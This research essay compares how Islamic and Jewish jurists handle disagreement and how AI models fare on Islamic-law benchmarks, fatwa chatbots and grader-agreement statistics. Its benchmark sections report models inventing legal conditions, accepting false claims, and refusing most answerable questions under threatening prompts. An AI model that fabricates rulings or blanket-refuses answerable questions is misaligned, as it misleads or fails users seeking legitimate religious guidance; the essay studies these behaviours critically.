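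Most jurists were fallibilists, according to *The Classical Juristic Debate on Whether Every Mujtahid was Correct* (2023). They held that God knows the correct answer but that jurists cannot be certain of it, so they should respect any position that a qualified colleague reached with full effort. Hanafis later summed up this attitude towards other schools by saying that their own school was right but might be wrong, and that the others were wrong but might be right.

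*The Economy of Certainty* (Zysow, 2013) connects the dispute to a wider one about whether law can rest on probability. In the book's foreword, the historian Robert Gleave explains that under infallibilism, two jurists who give opposite rulings can each be certain of being correct. Fallibilism let people accept the existence of rival schools without calling them all right. It prevailed in Central Asia, where nearly everyone was Hanafi, while infallibilism survived in more mixed regions. According to Encyclopaedia Iranica, a tenth-century imam of the Zaydi Shia south of the Caspian Sea used infallibilism to calm subjects who were divided between the teachings of two earlier imams.

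Twelver Shia law is the clearest example of a method that can yield different answers even though its jurists believe each question has one right answer. Early Twelver theorists rejected ijtihad and boasted that their law was based on certainty, in contrast to the Sunnis' conflicting rulings. From the thirteenth century, Twelver jurists came to accept ijtihad but remained fallibilists. They distinguish the actual rule, which God has laid down for every question and the hidden Twelfth Imam knows, from the ostensible rule that a jurist derives. In most cases nobody else can find out whether the two match. Khamenei and Sistani could therefore both believe that God has one rule on donor sperm and still give couples opposite answers.

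Infallibilist and fallibilist graders end up in much the same position when two careful answers contradict each other. An infallibilist passes both as correct. A fallibilist thinks one is wrong but often cannot tell which, so he has no good reason to fail either. But unlike the infallibilist, he can still hope for an argument that exposes the mistake, and he may trust his own derivation enough to mark down the answer that disagrees with it, in which case the score partly measures his confidence in his own reasoning.

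Al-Ghazālī holds that a jurist must be of upright character before other people may rely on his fatwa, but that his derivation can be sound even if he is not. By the same reasoning, a grader could judge an AI system's derivation sound without accepting the system as a mufti.

### Do jurists reason to the ruling or from it?

Some historians doubt that Islamic jurists usually started with a method and derived their verdicts from it, as assumed so far. In Gleave's summary of the debate, Sherman Jackson argues that legal theory (*usul al-fiqh*) mostly justifies rulings that jurists already hold. Wael Hallaq thinks its main function is to give jurists a workable way of deriving law from the sources, and he sees theory, rulings and social practice as closely connected. The Malaysian scholar Mohd Daud Bakar (1997) takes a view similar to Hallaq's, holding that the sole purpose of legal theory is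 to produce law.

An earlier article by Jackson helps explain his doubts. In *Scholarship in Plain English*, a review of that article, Daniel (2017) writes that jurists most often reasoned from the writings of earlier jurists instead of going back to scripture, a practice she calls "legal scaffolding". If most law developed this way, a theory about deriving rulings from scripture cannot describe how jurists reached most of their rulings.

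New questions are a useful test because there is no old ruling for the theory to justify. The evidence is mixed. Of the five jurists who opposed demolishing the Tamantit synagogue, three gave quite different reasons. It looks as if the jurists agreed on the result and then searched for grounds, though several good arguments can also support one conclusion. Butt's opinion on organ donation fits Hallaq's account better. He wrote it for a health service that wanted more donors, but his reasoning about death ruled out most donations of hearts, lungs and livers, so he was probably not just looking for a way to justify donation.

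Even a method that jurists use only to justify their verdicts can limit which verdicts they give. A Hanafi who wants to permit trading one kilo of iron for two has no accepted argument for it, because his school's rule on usury covers goods sold by weight. The method would then rule out some verdicts, but it might still allow several on a coin. Gleave reports Zysow's moderate view that jurists did see theory as informing their rulings but also knew how imperfectly it reconstructed their own practice.

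### Open texture and the right answer

Legal philosophers in the English-speaking world have had a similar dispute. H. L. A. Hart, in *The Concept of Law* (1961), argued that general words have a clear core and an uncertain edge, which he called open texture. A rule that bans vehicles from a park plainly covers a family car, but it is unclear whether it covers a child's electric toy car. The people who made the rule did not foresee toy cars, and they never decided whether they cared more about quiet or about children's fun. Hart held that existing law does not determine the answer in such a case, so the judge has to make a choice.

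Ronald Dworkin rejected this picture in works such as *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977). His best-known example is an American case of 1889, in which a young man murdered his grandfather to inherit under the grandfather's will. The statute on wills had no exception for murderers, but the court denied him the inheritance because nobody should profit from his own wrong. Dworkin concluded that law contains principles as well as rules, and that judges must look for the interpretation that best fits and justifies past law as a whole. He thought this interpretation gives a right answer in nearly every hard case, even if good lawyers never agree on it.

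The murdered grandfather is an easier case in Islamic law, because a hadith says that a killer does not inherit. But the hadith doesn't settle every case, because it can be unclear who counts as a "killer", just as it can be unclear what counts as a "vehicle". Shafi'is apply the hadith even to a man who kills his father by accident, while Malikis let him inherit from the estate, though not from the compensation for the death.

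Fallibilists resemble Dworkin, and infallibilists resemble Hart, but the comparison is imperfect. Hart attributed gaps in the law to lawmakers' limited foresight, and no Muslim jurist would say that God's foresight is limited. Hart's judge also has the authority to make his choice legally binding, while a mufti's choice at the edge of a rule binds nobody, and the next mufti may choose differently. A right answer of Dworkin's kind would not help a grader much, because only an ideal judge could identify it reliably, and the available graders are ordinary scholars who disagree about what fits their tradition best.

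### Two truths in Jewish law

The Talmud says that two schools of sages, the houses of Hillel and Shammai, disputed for three years over whose view was the law. A heavenly voice then declared that "these and those are the words of the living God", but that the law follows the house of Hillel. In this story, both opinions have religious truth, but people may act on only one of them.

Medieval commentators tried to explain how God's words could include both "permitted" and "prohibited". The Spanish commentator Yom Tov of Seville, known as the Ritva, passed on the French rabbis' explanation that God showed Moses forty-nine arguments for prohibiting and forty-nine for permitting every matter, and left the decision to the sages of each generation. On this account, the method is meant to leave the answer open, and the sages' decision settles it. Another Talmudic story supports their authority to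 decide. When Rabbi Eliezer called on miracles and a heavenly voice to prove him right about the purity of an oven, his colleagues answered that the Torah "is not in heaven" and followed the majority.

Majority rule worked while the sages sat together and voted, but it is harder to apply now that poskim rule separately. Moshe Feinstein, the American authority who opposed early heart transplants, took up this problem in the introduction to his collected responsa, *Igrot Moshe*, where he asked how anyone can dare to rule when he may be wrong. He distinguished the truth as heaven knows it from the truth a posek must rule by. If a posek studies the Talmud and the codes as thoroughly as he can, with due seriousness and fear of God, the conclusion that seems right to him is the truth for purposes of ruling. He must teach it, and he deserves his reward even if heaven's truth is different.

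Feinstein's two truths resemble the Twelver distinction between actual and ostensible rules. On his account, calling a posek wrong means faulting him for overlooking a passage in the Talmud, misreading a code or ruling carelessly, rather than for missing heaven's truth. Another posek can find these faults by checking the work.

### The case of cultivated meat

Cultivated meat is a test case for these positions. The Torah forbids eating flesh taken from a living animal and forbids cooking meat in milk. Suppose a company grows a burger from cells taken from a living cow. A posek has to decide whether the cells count as flesh and whether the burger counts as meat.

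| Do the cells count as flesh from a living animal? | Does the burger count as meat? | May a Jew eat it? | May he melt cheese on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Either | No | No |
| No | Yes | Yes | No |
| No | No | Yes | Yes |

A posek who thinks the cells are not flesh can argue that Jewish law generally ignores things too small to see with the naked eye. His opponent can answer that the company knows exactly what it took, and that everything in the burger grew from those cells. For the middle row, the posek must also explain why this beef need not come from a slaughtered animal, as kosher beef normally must. Even the bottom row might come with a precaution. Isserles advised people who serve meat in almond milk to put almonds on the table, so that guests don't mistake the milk for dairy.

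Rabbis have disagreed about cultivated meat. In January 2023 David Lau, then Israel's Ashkenazi chief rabbi, ruled that one company's cultivated steak could be kosher and *pareve* (neither meat nor dairy). Other rabbinic authorities think that a product grown from an animal's cells is meat.

None of these theories determines which side is right. For Hart, a severed leg would be a clear case of "flesh" and a sample of cells a borderline one. Dworkin would have the poskim look for the best account of the dietary laws, which they were already doing. By Feinstein's standard, both sides may have ruled truly. A grader who accepts any of these views has no reason to fail an answer for saying "pareve" or "meat". He can still fail one that permits the cheeseburger on the grounds that beef and milk are both kosher, because the school's method doesn't support that reasoning.

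Small changes in the question can also affect whether jurists disagree. The International Islamic Fiqh Academy allows Muslims to eat meat grown from a living animal's cells, under certain conditions, while some Muslim jurists require cells from an animal slaughtered by Islamic rules. But both should permit a burger grown from the cells of a properly slaughtered cow in a medium free of anything prohibited. A test question that leaves out where the cells came from would make them appear to disagree about this burger too.

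### What to do while the verdict is open

People still have to eat, pay and marry while scholars disagree. Jewish law has rules for acting under doubt. The most general is to be strict if the doubt concerns biblical law and lenient if it concerns rabbinic law. The Talmud also applies this rule to disputes between scholars. If two sages disagree and neither is the greater authority, people should follow the stricter one on a biblical matter and the more lenient one on a rabbinic matter.

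These rules can determine whether someone may eat cultivated meat with dairy without determining whether it counts as meat. Biblical law forbids eating beef cooked in milk, but in the view Karo adopted, the ban on eating chicken cooked in milk is only rabbinic. A diner who cannot resolve whether cultivated meat counts as meat should therefore not eat cultivated beef cooked in cream, but he may eat cultivated chicken cooked in cream.

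Poskim also have to make choices when they apply the rules for doubt. Many are lenient even in biblical law if a case contains two independent doubts, so they have to decide how many doubts there are. Property disputes follow a different rule, which requires the person who wants to take money from someone else to prove his claim. And strictness gives no clear guidance when either choice could break biblical law. A surgeon who refuses to take a brain-dead patient's heart avoids a possible murder, but the patient waiting for it may die. Poskim who remain in doubt usually forbid the operation, because nobody may kill one person to save another.

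Islamic law has similar tools, though they don't all lead to the same answer. Encyclopaedia Iranica explains that a Twelver may practise precaution (*ihtiyat*), acting so that he meets his obligations on every credible view. He still needs a jurist to tell him which views are credible. A cautious owner of bitcoin would pay alms tax on his coins in case they are wealth, and would buy nothing with them in case they are not. Although these choices rest on contradictory premises, he would meet his obligations whichever view is correct.

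Al-Ghazālī presumes the opposite, that no duty applies in any new case until a text, or an analogy drawn from one, shows otherwise. The owner would then owe no tax until someone produced a good argument that he did. This default gives a clear result when nobody can find any evidence, but it doesn't help much when jurists disagree about whether an analogy to gold is good evidence. A jurist may also decline to answer. Al-Ghazālī recalls that Malik, the founder of the Maliki school, was once asked forty questions and answered "I don't know" to thirty-six.

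### When language models interpret one rule

AI systems also disagree when they apply the same written rule. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) tested five language models on 56 rules adapted from the principles Anthropic published for its model Claude. The models read real conversations between people and a chatbot and judged whether each reply complied with a rule. For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For two very general rules, one of which told the chatbot to show a desire only for humanity's benefit, this happened in more than 85 percent.

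He and colleagues measured disagreement by entropy, which is zero when all judges agree and, for a yes-or-no question, one when they split evenly. A four-to-one split among five models gives 0.72, and a three-to-two split 0.97. They took the five rules with the most disagreement and told the models how to interpret them, using twelve strategies from American law. One strategy was to read the words narrowly, and another was to read them broadly in light of their purpose. Across 5,000 conversations, disagreement was usually highest, or close to it, when the models received no strategy. Disagreement fell under many strategies for some rules and under only a few for others.

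This suggests that telling a model which school's method to use should usually make its answers more consistent. It doesn't guarantee this, because narrowing the set of strategies can increase entropy, contrary to the theoretical argument by He and colleagues. Suppose nine strategies out of ten lead to "permitted" and one leads to "prohibited", which gives an entropy of 0.47. If a rule-maker then allows only the dissenting strategy and one of the others, the entropy rises to 1. Similarly, jurists from four schools might mostly agree on a question that divides the Hanafis evenly.

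Rewording the rules worked even better. In this experiment, one model judged each conversation under all twelve strategies, while another rewrote the rule. The average entropy of a rule against torture and slavery fell from 0.265 to 0.027. But the original rule required the chatbot to discourage and oppose these things, while the new one only prohibited it from promoting or condoning them. A reply that never mentions torture clearly satisfies the new rule but arguably breaks the old one. Most of the seven people who checked the revisions saw no substantial change in meaning, which seems too generous for this rule. A school can't reword a verse of the Qur'an to make its jurists agree, though a council drafting a resolution can choose words that make agreement more likely.

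The experiment cannot show whether the models disagreed because the rules leave the answer open or because some models made mistakes, since nobody established which judgments were competent. The models were also fairly small ones from 2024 and 2025, and stronger models might disagree less. A grader faces the same difficulty when two muftis disagree about a coin, but can ask them to explain their rulings and check whether either has misread a source.

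## How do current AI systems handle questions that must be derived?

In most tests of Islamic law, AI systems must give rulings that jurists wrote down long ago. *IslamicLegalBench* also uses old texts, but 75 of its 718 items require something closer to derivation. In 63, the model must identify a ruling's illa, the feature that makes the ruling apply. In the other 12, it must extend a ruling to new facts by analogy.

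A scholar of Islamic law read 38 source texts and wrote 271 questions with answers for the test. The researchers turned these into 13 kinds of task. The texts belong to the four Sunni schools, the Twelver and Zaydi branches of Shia Islam, and the Zahiri school, which rejects analogy. Easy tasks involve naming a book's author or saying whether the book discusses a topic. Harder ones require an exact list, such as the conditions of an advance-payment sale.

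In mid to late 2025, the researchers gave the questions to nine models, once without examples and once with a few solved questions in the prompt. OpenAI's o3 marked the responses against the reference answers, and two experts who re-marked a sample largely agreed with its marks. The table shows how two of the strongest models did on four tasks.

| Task | Claude Sonnet 4.5, without and with examples | GPT-5, without and with examples |
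|---|---|---|
| Say which other jurists an author cites on a point | 36%, 35% | 40%, 47% |
| List the conditions of a contract | 56%, 38% | 44%, 47% |
| Identify the illa of a ruling | 78%, 75% | 83%, 78% |
| Apply a ruling to new facts | 83%, 58% | 75%, 50% |

Both models were much better at explaining why a rule exists than at reporting what a particular book contains. (The scores for listing conditions appear to include six trick questions, which may have lowered them.)

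High scores on the easiest recall task are weak evidence of recall. The task has 267 yes-or-no questions about whether a book covers a topic. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that scored 31 percent on the whole test, got 98 percent of these right when given examples, more than GPT-5 did. The topics came from the scholar's reading of the same books, so the right answer is probably almost always "yes".

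### How much can twelve questions show?

In the last row of the table, both models lost 25 points when the researchers added examples that should have helped. With only 12 analogy items, that is a drop of three right answers, from ten to seven for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from nine to six for GPT-5. The 95 percent confidence interval for ten out of twelve (83 percent) is about 55 to 95 percent. The interval for seven out of twelve is about 32 to 81 percent, so the two overlap widely.

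Both rounds used the same twelve questions, which makes the comparison somewhat more precise. But if exactly three of Claude's answers changed, and each was equally likely to change in either direction, all three would change in the same direction a quarter of the time.

The other models' results offer little evidence that the examples lowered scores. Analogy scores fell for three models, rose for five and stayed the same for one. Together the nine models gave 53 right answers out of 108 without examples and 54 with them. Weaker models mostly improved while the two leaders' scores fell, as one would expect if luck had helped the leaders in the first round.

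Small tasks also distort the overall scores. GPT-5's 67.65 percent, the best result, is a plain average of its scores on the 13 tasks, so the 12 analogy items count as much as the 267 yes-or-no questions. Its overall score rose by 2.2 points with examples. But its right answers on the five-item task comparing positions across schools went from one to three, which alone added 3.1 points. Without that task, GPT-5 would have done slightly worse with examples than without them.

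The 63 items on the illa are better evidence. GPT-5 scored 83 percent on them, with an interval of about 71 to 90 percent, so it can evidently explain the reasons behind many classical rulings.

### Does fluent reasoning hide weak knowledge?

The researchers think models do well on the reasoning tasks because they can generalise about legal principles without knowing the texts. A model that has read a lot about gharar (excessive uncertainty) can explain why a sale is invalid without remembering what a particular jurist wrote about it. When a question requires an exact list, general knowledge isn't enough, and the model fills the gaps with plausible conditions.

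The researchers' main example compares two of Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers about al-Quduri's Hanafi compendium. The model correctly explained why the school prohibits selling one debt for another. But when it listed Abu Hanifa's conditions for an advance-payment sale, it said that the goods must be available and that the parties must specify the place of delivery. Neither condition is among the six in the stored answer, so the researchers counted both as inventions.

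Both of the model's "inventions" are Hanafi doctrine, which makes this example less convincing than it looks. The *Hidaya*, a standard twelfth-century Hanafi commentary that draws on al-Quduri's compendium, attributes seven conditions to Abu Hanifa. The seventh is the place of delivery, if the goods are costly to carry. The *Hidaya* also requires the goods to be available from the time of the contract until delivery. The model still left out some of the conditions in the stored answer. If a stored answer can be incomplete on a question that students look up in a manual, test makers should be even more careful with new questions.

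The researchers' explanation may still be right in general, since the models also did badly at naming the jurists an author cites. But markers can also judge one kind of task more strictly than the other. A list with five of six conditions is clearly incomplete, whereas an explanation of an illa can take many forms and still match the stored one. The marker scored only the final answer, because the test has no stored reasoning to compare with the model's. Some of the higher scores on reasoning may therefore reflect easier marking.

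### New facts and old questions

In the paper's example of an analogy item, a man sells a car that he intends to buy next week. The model must apply the rule that nobody may sell what he does not own. A thirteenth-century jurist would have answered the same question about a horse at once, and the reasoning is the same for a car.

Every item in *IslamicLegalBench* has a reference answer, including the 12 analogy items, which require a model to extend a settled rule to new objects. A model that got all 12 right would have shown that it can do this, but not that it can handle a contested new question. Cryptocurrency raises such questions because jurists disagree about which old rule applies to it. A scholar who wrote a reference answer on whether heirs can divide bitcoin would have to side with one Hanafi seminary against the other.

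The test includes 51 trick questions, each containing a false claim that the model should correct, such as calling a Hanafi book Maliki. When given no examples, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted 3 of the false claims, GPT-5 accepted 9 and GPT-OSS-120B accepted 41. New questions can also contain false claims. A user could ask how to divide his father's bitcoin "since the Hanafi school recognises it as property", and a good answer would point out that the school has no recognised position. The trick questions do not show which models would notice this kind of mistake, because they concern books, authors, dates and lists of conditions.

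### Knowing when not to answer

*Sacred or Synthetic?* tested whether models sometimes answer "I don't know", as a cautious mufti does. Its question set, FiqhQA, has 120 questions, mostly on worship, each in Arabic and English and with a separate answer for each of the four Sunni schools, which makes 960 question-answer pairs. One question is whether Muslims may hold a funeral prayer for someone whose body is elsewhere. Hanafis and Malikis say no, while Shafi'is and Hanbalis say yes.

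The answers come from an encyclopedia of Islamic law published by Kuwait's religious affairs ministry. The researchers chose established rulings and left out fatwas, which depend more on the questioner's situation. They say completely new questions, which require ijtihad, are harder than the ones they tested.

When the researchers only asked for an answer, GPT-4o did best in English, with 46 percent fully correct. They then retested the models on a tenth of the questions, telling them to say "I don't know" if they had the slightest doubt and threatening them with jail if they didn't. In Arabic, Gemini 2.0 Flash declined 90 percent of these questions, answered about 9 percent correctly and got about 1 percent wrong. In English, Gemini declined only 20 percent, while GPT-4o declined none and got about 45 percent wrong.

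A sterner prompt added that the user would go to prison for the model's mistakes. Oddly, this made Fanar, a Qatari model for Arabic and English, decline fewer questions in English, 4 percent compared with 25 percent under the milder prompt. In Arabic, it declined 84 percent under the sterner prompt. If a model declined questions because they were beyond its knowledge, its rate of declining shouldn't change this much with the language and the size of the threat.

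With the warning, Gemini avoided nearly all errors in Arabic by refusing to answer, but every question had an answer in the encyclopedia. Without the warning, it had answered 26 percent of the Arabic questions fully correctly and another 51 percent partly correctly, so refusing withheld many useful answers. The experiment also cannot show whether a model can distinguish a settled question from a new one, because it included no new questions.

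The models in *IslamicLegalBench* received no such threats and rarely declined. On the analogy items without examples, the nine models refused twice in 108 attempts. A refusal lowers the percentage of correct answers as much as an error does, so the overall score does little to encourage refusals. However, the researchers report invented content separately and argue that an honest refusal deserves some credit.

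### A test with new questions

Omar Amer's master's thesis at the Franco-Arab University of Africa in Mali did include new questions. The Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo describes the thesis, whose title translates roughly as "Mechanical fatwas: the Islamic view and the challenge of human acceptance". Amer asked models such as ChatGPT and Bard 30 questions, on topics ranging from prayer and divorce to cryptocurrency, smart contracts, genetic modification and organ donation. He compared the answers with reliable sources and jurists' opinions.

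Most of the results the newspaper describes concern older questions. One model answered that Muslims may combine two prayers only while travelling or during *hadana*, a family-law term for child custody. Another answered that a supplication many Shafi'is recite at dawn invalidates the whole prayer, a view no Sunni school holds.

Two of the newspaper's examples apply an old rule to new technology, as with the car. When asked whether a bank may use AI to set interest rates, ChatGPT answered that interest is prohibited whether a person or a machine sets it. When asked about paying alms tax through an app, Bard mentioned that the money must reach people entitled to it but omitted that the payer must intend it as alms.

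Comparing an answer about cryptocurrency with "the opinions of jurists" does not produce a clear mark, because some jurists permit it and others prohibit it, so either answer agrees with some of them. Amer's results also come from old models, including Bard, which Google renamed Gemini in February 2024, so we can learn little from them about current systems.

Some of the more recent research uses older models. *Digital Authority and Islamic Legal Reasoning* (Jan, 2026) compared fatwas on yoga from Islamic institutions and scholars with answers from GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Because yoga is a contested subject, this design is more relevant than a test on classical manuals. *الذكاء الاصطناعي وأثره في الفهم الخاطئ للأحكام الشرعية* (Abdullah, 2026) put difficult legal questions to Copilot, DeepSeek and Gemini but compared their answers with jurists' settled positions.

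Models released in 2026 may do better on all these tests, especially if they can search legal texts before they answer. The models tested in *IslamicLegalBench* had no search tools. *IslamicLegalBench* at one point calls their weakness on exact texts a "fundamental architectural limitation", but later describes its results as a picture of current systems and not a permanent limit. The later description seems safer, since a test of nine existing models cannot show what future models will be unable to do.

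### Sending new questions to a mufti

Some services avoid asking a model to derive anything. Qatar's Ministry of Endowments and Islamic Affairs runs Fatwa Chat, which searches more than 400,000 verified fatwas from the website Islamweb and answers users on WhatsApp and Telegram. IslamOnline (2026) reports that the service uses Fanar and refers novel, complex questions that need ijtihad to human muftis. *IslamicLegalBench* describes a similar Saudi robot that uses only approved fatwas and connects the user to a scholar when those fatwas don't cover a question.

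This arrangement depends on recognising that a question is new. Search software looks for the fatwa whose meaning is closest to the user's question, and among 400,000 fatwas it will nearly always find something similar. Suppose a man's heirs ask about purchases that his trading program made after he died. The search might return a fatwa about a human agent whose principal dies. Applying that ruling requires deciding whether a program is enough like an agent, which is much the same judgment a jurist makes when reasoning by analogy. If the software treats the fatwa as a match, it has in effect derived a ruling, with no notice to the user.

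New questions are probably rare, which makes them harder to catch. Suppose a service receives 10,000 questions, of which 200 are new. It refers 90 percent of the new ones to muftis, and 5 percent of the settled ones by mistake. The muftis would receive 180 new questions and 490 settled ones, so nearly three quarters of their work would be unnecessary. The service would still answer 20 new questions as if they were settled. A more cautious service would miss fewer new questions but send the muftis more settled ones.

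At a forum in Doha that IslamOnline helped organise, the ministry reported that 99 percent of users were satisfied. That figure doesn't measure how many new questions the service missed, because a user who receives a clear answer from a verified fatwa usually can't tell that the fatwa concerned a different case. The ministry could measure this by submitting questions that its own muftis consider new and counting how many the service refers.

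According to CSIS's *Chat GPMufti*, the United Arab Emirates discontinued its Virtual Ifta programme within two years, as the government turned to business uses of AI.

### What fatwa bodies allow

Religious authorities generally accept AI as a research tool but not as a mufti. In September 2025 Egypt's grand mufti, Nazir Ayyad, answered a man who often consulted several AI apps about his own situation. *حكم استخدام تطبيقات الذكاء الاصطناعي (AI) في الاستفتاء*, the ruling from Egypt's Dar al-Ifta, bars Muslims from relying on such apps for a fatwa, on the grounds that no program yet matches a human mufti, who has the full range of scholarly tools and considers how a fatwa should vary with time, place and personal circumstances.

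The ruling itself answers a new question, and Dar al-Ifta files it under nawazil. Ayyad starts by presuming that AI is lawful, then adds that a means has the same ruling as the purpose it serves. His objection depends partly on what programs can do "until now", so better systems could in principle weaken it. They would still not satisfy authorities who also require a mufti to have good character or sincere intentions.

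Universiti Malaysia Kelantan's *The Shariah Rulings on the Use of AI in Issuing Fatwas* similarly permits AI to support research for a fatwa, provided it does not take over the mufti's authority. *IslamicLegalBench* reports that Nahdlatul Ulama, the Indonesian organisation, prohibits chatbots from issuing fatwas, and that the International Islamic Fiqh Academy requires qualified scholars to vet AI output on religious matters. None of these positions prevents a model from reporting what jurists have ruled, but a user may treat a confident report as a fatwa.

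### Answering, listing views or referring

A model that knows the ruling on a settled question should normally give it. For example, sending a widow to a mufti to learn that her share is one eighth wastes time, unless the facts of her case are unclear.

A single verdict on a contested question is misleading. Suppose the heirs of a Hanafi man ask whether they can divide his bitcoin. A model gives them a more accurate answer by explaining that the Karachi and Zakariyya seminaries disagree about whether bitcoin is wealth than by just saying "yes" or "no". A grader can also check that explanation without deciding which seminary is right.

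A model that lists views must attribute each one correctly, and naming the jurists an author cites was among the hardest tasks for the leading models in *IslamicLegalBench*. A model with a search tool would probably find a recent fatwa more easily than a page of a medieval book, but it could still misreport the fatwa, as Asif and Sultan did when they counted the academy's postponement of a ruling on cryptocurrency as a prohibition. A list also lets users pick whichever view suits them, which many jurists condemn.

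A mufti can ask the heirs about facts they did not think to mention, such as whether their father held actual coins or a fund that tracks the price. But referring the heirs to a mufti doesn't remove the disagreement. A mufti trained at Karachi will probably give them a different answer from one trained at Zakariyya, so by choosing the mufti, a service may also determine the verdict. It should at least tell the heirs that Hanafi muftis disagree before it sends them to one.

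Referral matters most when no choice is acceptable under every view and the user cannot undo a mistake. Someone unsure whether he owes alms tax on bitcoin can pay it and satisfy both seminaries. A family deciding whether to let surgeons take a brain-dead relative's heart has no such option. A list of opinions might help them understand the disagreement, but they would still need someone to advise them on their own case.

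If nobody has ruled on a question, a model has no views to list. For the purchases made by the dead man's trading program, it could say that it found no ruling, describe the old rule about agents, explain why a program might be different, and refer the heirs to a mufti. The mufti could then use the model's analysis as a draft and check it before ruling, which fits the supporting role that Universiti Malaysia Kelantan allows.

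## Does expert agreement fall as questions become newer?

Two muftis grading an AI answer about bitcoin would probably agree less often than if they were grading one about a widow's share of an inheritance. Hanafi muftis have published opposite rulings on cryptocurrency, but none disputes the widow's eighth. It is much harder to say how far agreement falls, because most published figures come from graders who had the correct answer in front of them, or from other professions.

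### Agreement and chance

Two graders who mark answers at random will still agree some of the time. Kappa corrects for this. It subtracts the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement, then divides the result by the most that the graders could have gained over chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 when the graders always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as chance predicts. Suppose two graders pass or fail 100 answers:

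| Answers on which they agree | Share of answers each grader passes | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 50% | 50% | 0.80 |
| 90 | 90% | 82% | 0.44 |
| 65 | 50% | 50% | 0.30 |

In the second row, chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 percent, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44. The graders both pass 85 answers, both fail 5 and disagree on 10. When one grader fails an answer, the other also fails it half the time, compared with nine times out of ten in the first row. A test maker who wants graders to catch the same bad answers should therefore prefer the pair in the first row, although both pairs agree on 90 answers.

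Researchers interpret a low kappa differently when most answers get the same label. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), three experts agreed on 92.6 percent of labels, most of which were "correct". The paper argues that this imbalance lowers kappa, and reports an adjusted figure of 0.85. But the adjustment treats both labels as equally common (2 × 0.926 − 1 = 0.85), so it only puts the raw agreement on a different scale. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) gives more weight to a low kappa. In one category, three AI models gave nearly every answer the same label but disagreed on which few answers deserved the other label. The safest practice is to report raw agreement, kappa and how often each grader used each label.

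### Two experts with the answer in front of them

In *IslamicLegalBench*, two experts in Islamic law marked 140 AI answers from the test's seven harder kinds of task. They marked each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or a refusal. They worked from a written manual, did not communicate, and saw neither each other's marks nor those of the AI judge. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.73 for these marks and 0.72 for whether an answer contained invented content. A common rule of thumb is that kappa should be at least 0.60, though many textbooks set the minimum at 0.80.

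Both experts compared the AI answers with a stored reference answer, so these figures do not show that they agreed about Islamic law. For example, the reference answer on selling a car before buying it is "invalid", so an expert who thought the sale valid would still have to mark "valid" as incorrect. Having reference answers also allowed two people to grade answers from seven schools without deriving any rulings themselves.

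Graders can even agree because they share a faulty reference answer. The stored list of conditions for an advance-payment sale omits the place of delivery, which is a genuine Hanafi condition. Two careful experts following the manual would both mark that condition as invented, which would raise kappa.

The researchers didn't measure agreement on the reference answers themselves. They considered this unnecessary because their scholar took the answers directly from authoritative books. That is a fair reason to expect few disputes about what a page contains, although a second reader might have noticed missing conditions. It doesn't apply to new questions, because the scholar would have no page to take an answer from.

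Agreement varies considerably even among tests of Islamic knowledge. *From RAG to Agentic RAG for Faithful Islamic Question Answering* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.51 between human annotators in a check of 200 items, balanced by language (Arabic and English) and difficulty. In *Sacred or Synthetic?*, graders rated how close each answer was to a stored one on a scale from 1 to 3. One AI judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, agreed with human graders at 0.73 in English but only 0.46 in Arabic, on a measure similar to kappa. If language and marking scheme can matter this much, a lower kappa on a separate test of new questions would not show that novelty caused the difference.

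### Six thousand fatwas on Islamic finance

The largest count of agreement among scholars of Islamic law comes from banking. An Islamic bank usually has a Shariah supervisory board, a group of scholars who certify that its products are lawful. The General Council of Islamic Banks and Financial Institutions (CIBAFI), an industry body, sampled about 6,000 fatwas by more than a hundred scholars and found 90 percent of them consistent across banks. *Corporate Governance and Shariah Compliance in Institutions Offering Islamic Financial Services* (Grais and Pellegrini, 2006) takes these figures from the proceedings of a Harvard forum and does not explain how CIBAFI chose the fatwas or what it counted as consistent.

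Modern banking has raised many new questions, so this evidence is more relevant than a test drawn from classical manuals. Grais and Pellegrini infer that scholars interpret the sources consistently and that the boards are substantially independent of management. Both inferences seem too strong when we don't know how often the boards approve what they review. Suppose two boards each approve 95 percent of products and decide independently of each other. They will give the same verdict 90.5 percent of the time (0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05), but their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, will be zero.

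A high approval rate is plausible, because a bank asks its board about products it wants to sell and can revise a doubtful one before asking. Consistency between boards could also be higher because some scholars sit on several, as Grais and Pellegrini mention. When the same scholar approves a contract at two banks, this doesn't show that different scholars agree. Outsiders would have found it hard to check the boards' rulings, since only two of the 13 banks that Grais and Pellegrini reviewed disclosed the fatwas authorising their products.

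Grais and Pellegrini expected the number of conflicting fatwas to increase as the industry grew, but that number can increase while the rate of agreement stays the same. If a tenth of fatwas conflict, doubling the total from 6,000 to 12,000 doubles the number of conflicting ones from 600 to 1,200. To show that scholars agree less on newer questions, CIBAFI would have had to compare the first fatwas on a product with later ones, or fatwas on new products with fatwas on old ones.

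Later work does not make that comparison. Abdul Khir, Laldin and Syafril's study of Malaysian and Gulf fatwas on Islamic banking, listed in the Journal of Islamic Finance (2026), compares the reasoning in selected rulings but does not sample fatwas by age. I know of no study that varies how new religious questions are and measures how much graders agree, though one may exist.

### What doctors disagree about

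Medicine has much better data on how experts grade AI answers. In HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical answers, physicians decide whether a response meets a criterion, such as referring the user to emergency care when needed. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgments by 186 physicians. The physicians disagreed on 22.5 percent of 29,511 cases, nearly all of which had two graders.

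The physicians agreed 77.5 percent of the time, but they marked criteria as met 77 percent of the time, so chance alone would produce agreement of about 65 percent. That implies a kappa of a little under 0.4. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, two physicians agreed on 75.6 percent of 911 items, but their kappa was higher, at 0.51, because their marks were more evenly divided. HealthBench's own report gives a lower figure for agreement between physicians, 55 to 75 percent, probably because its measure gives the rarer "not met" marks as much weight as the common ones.

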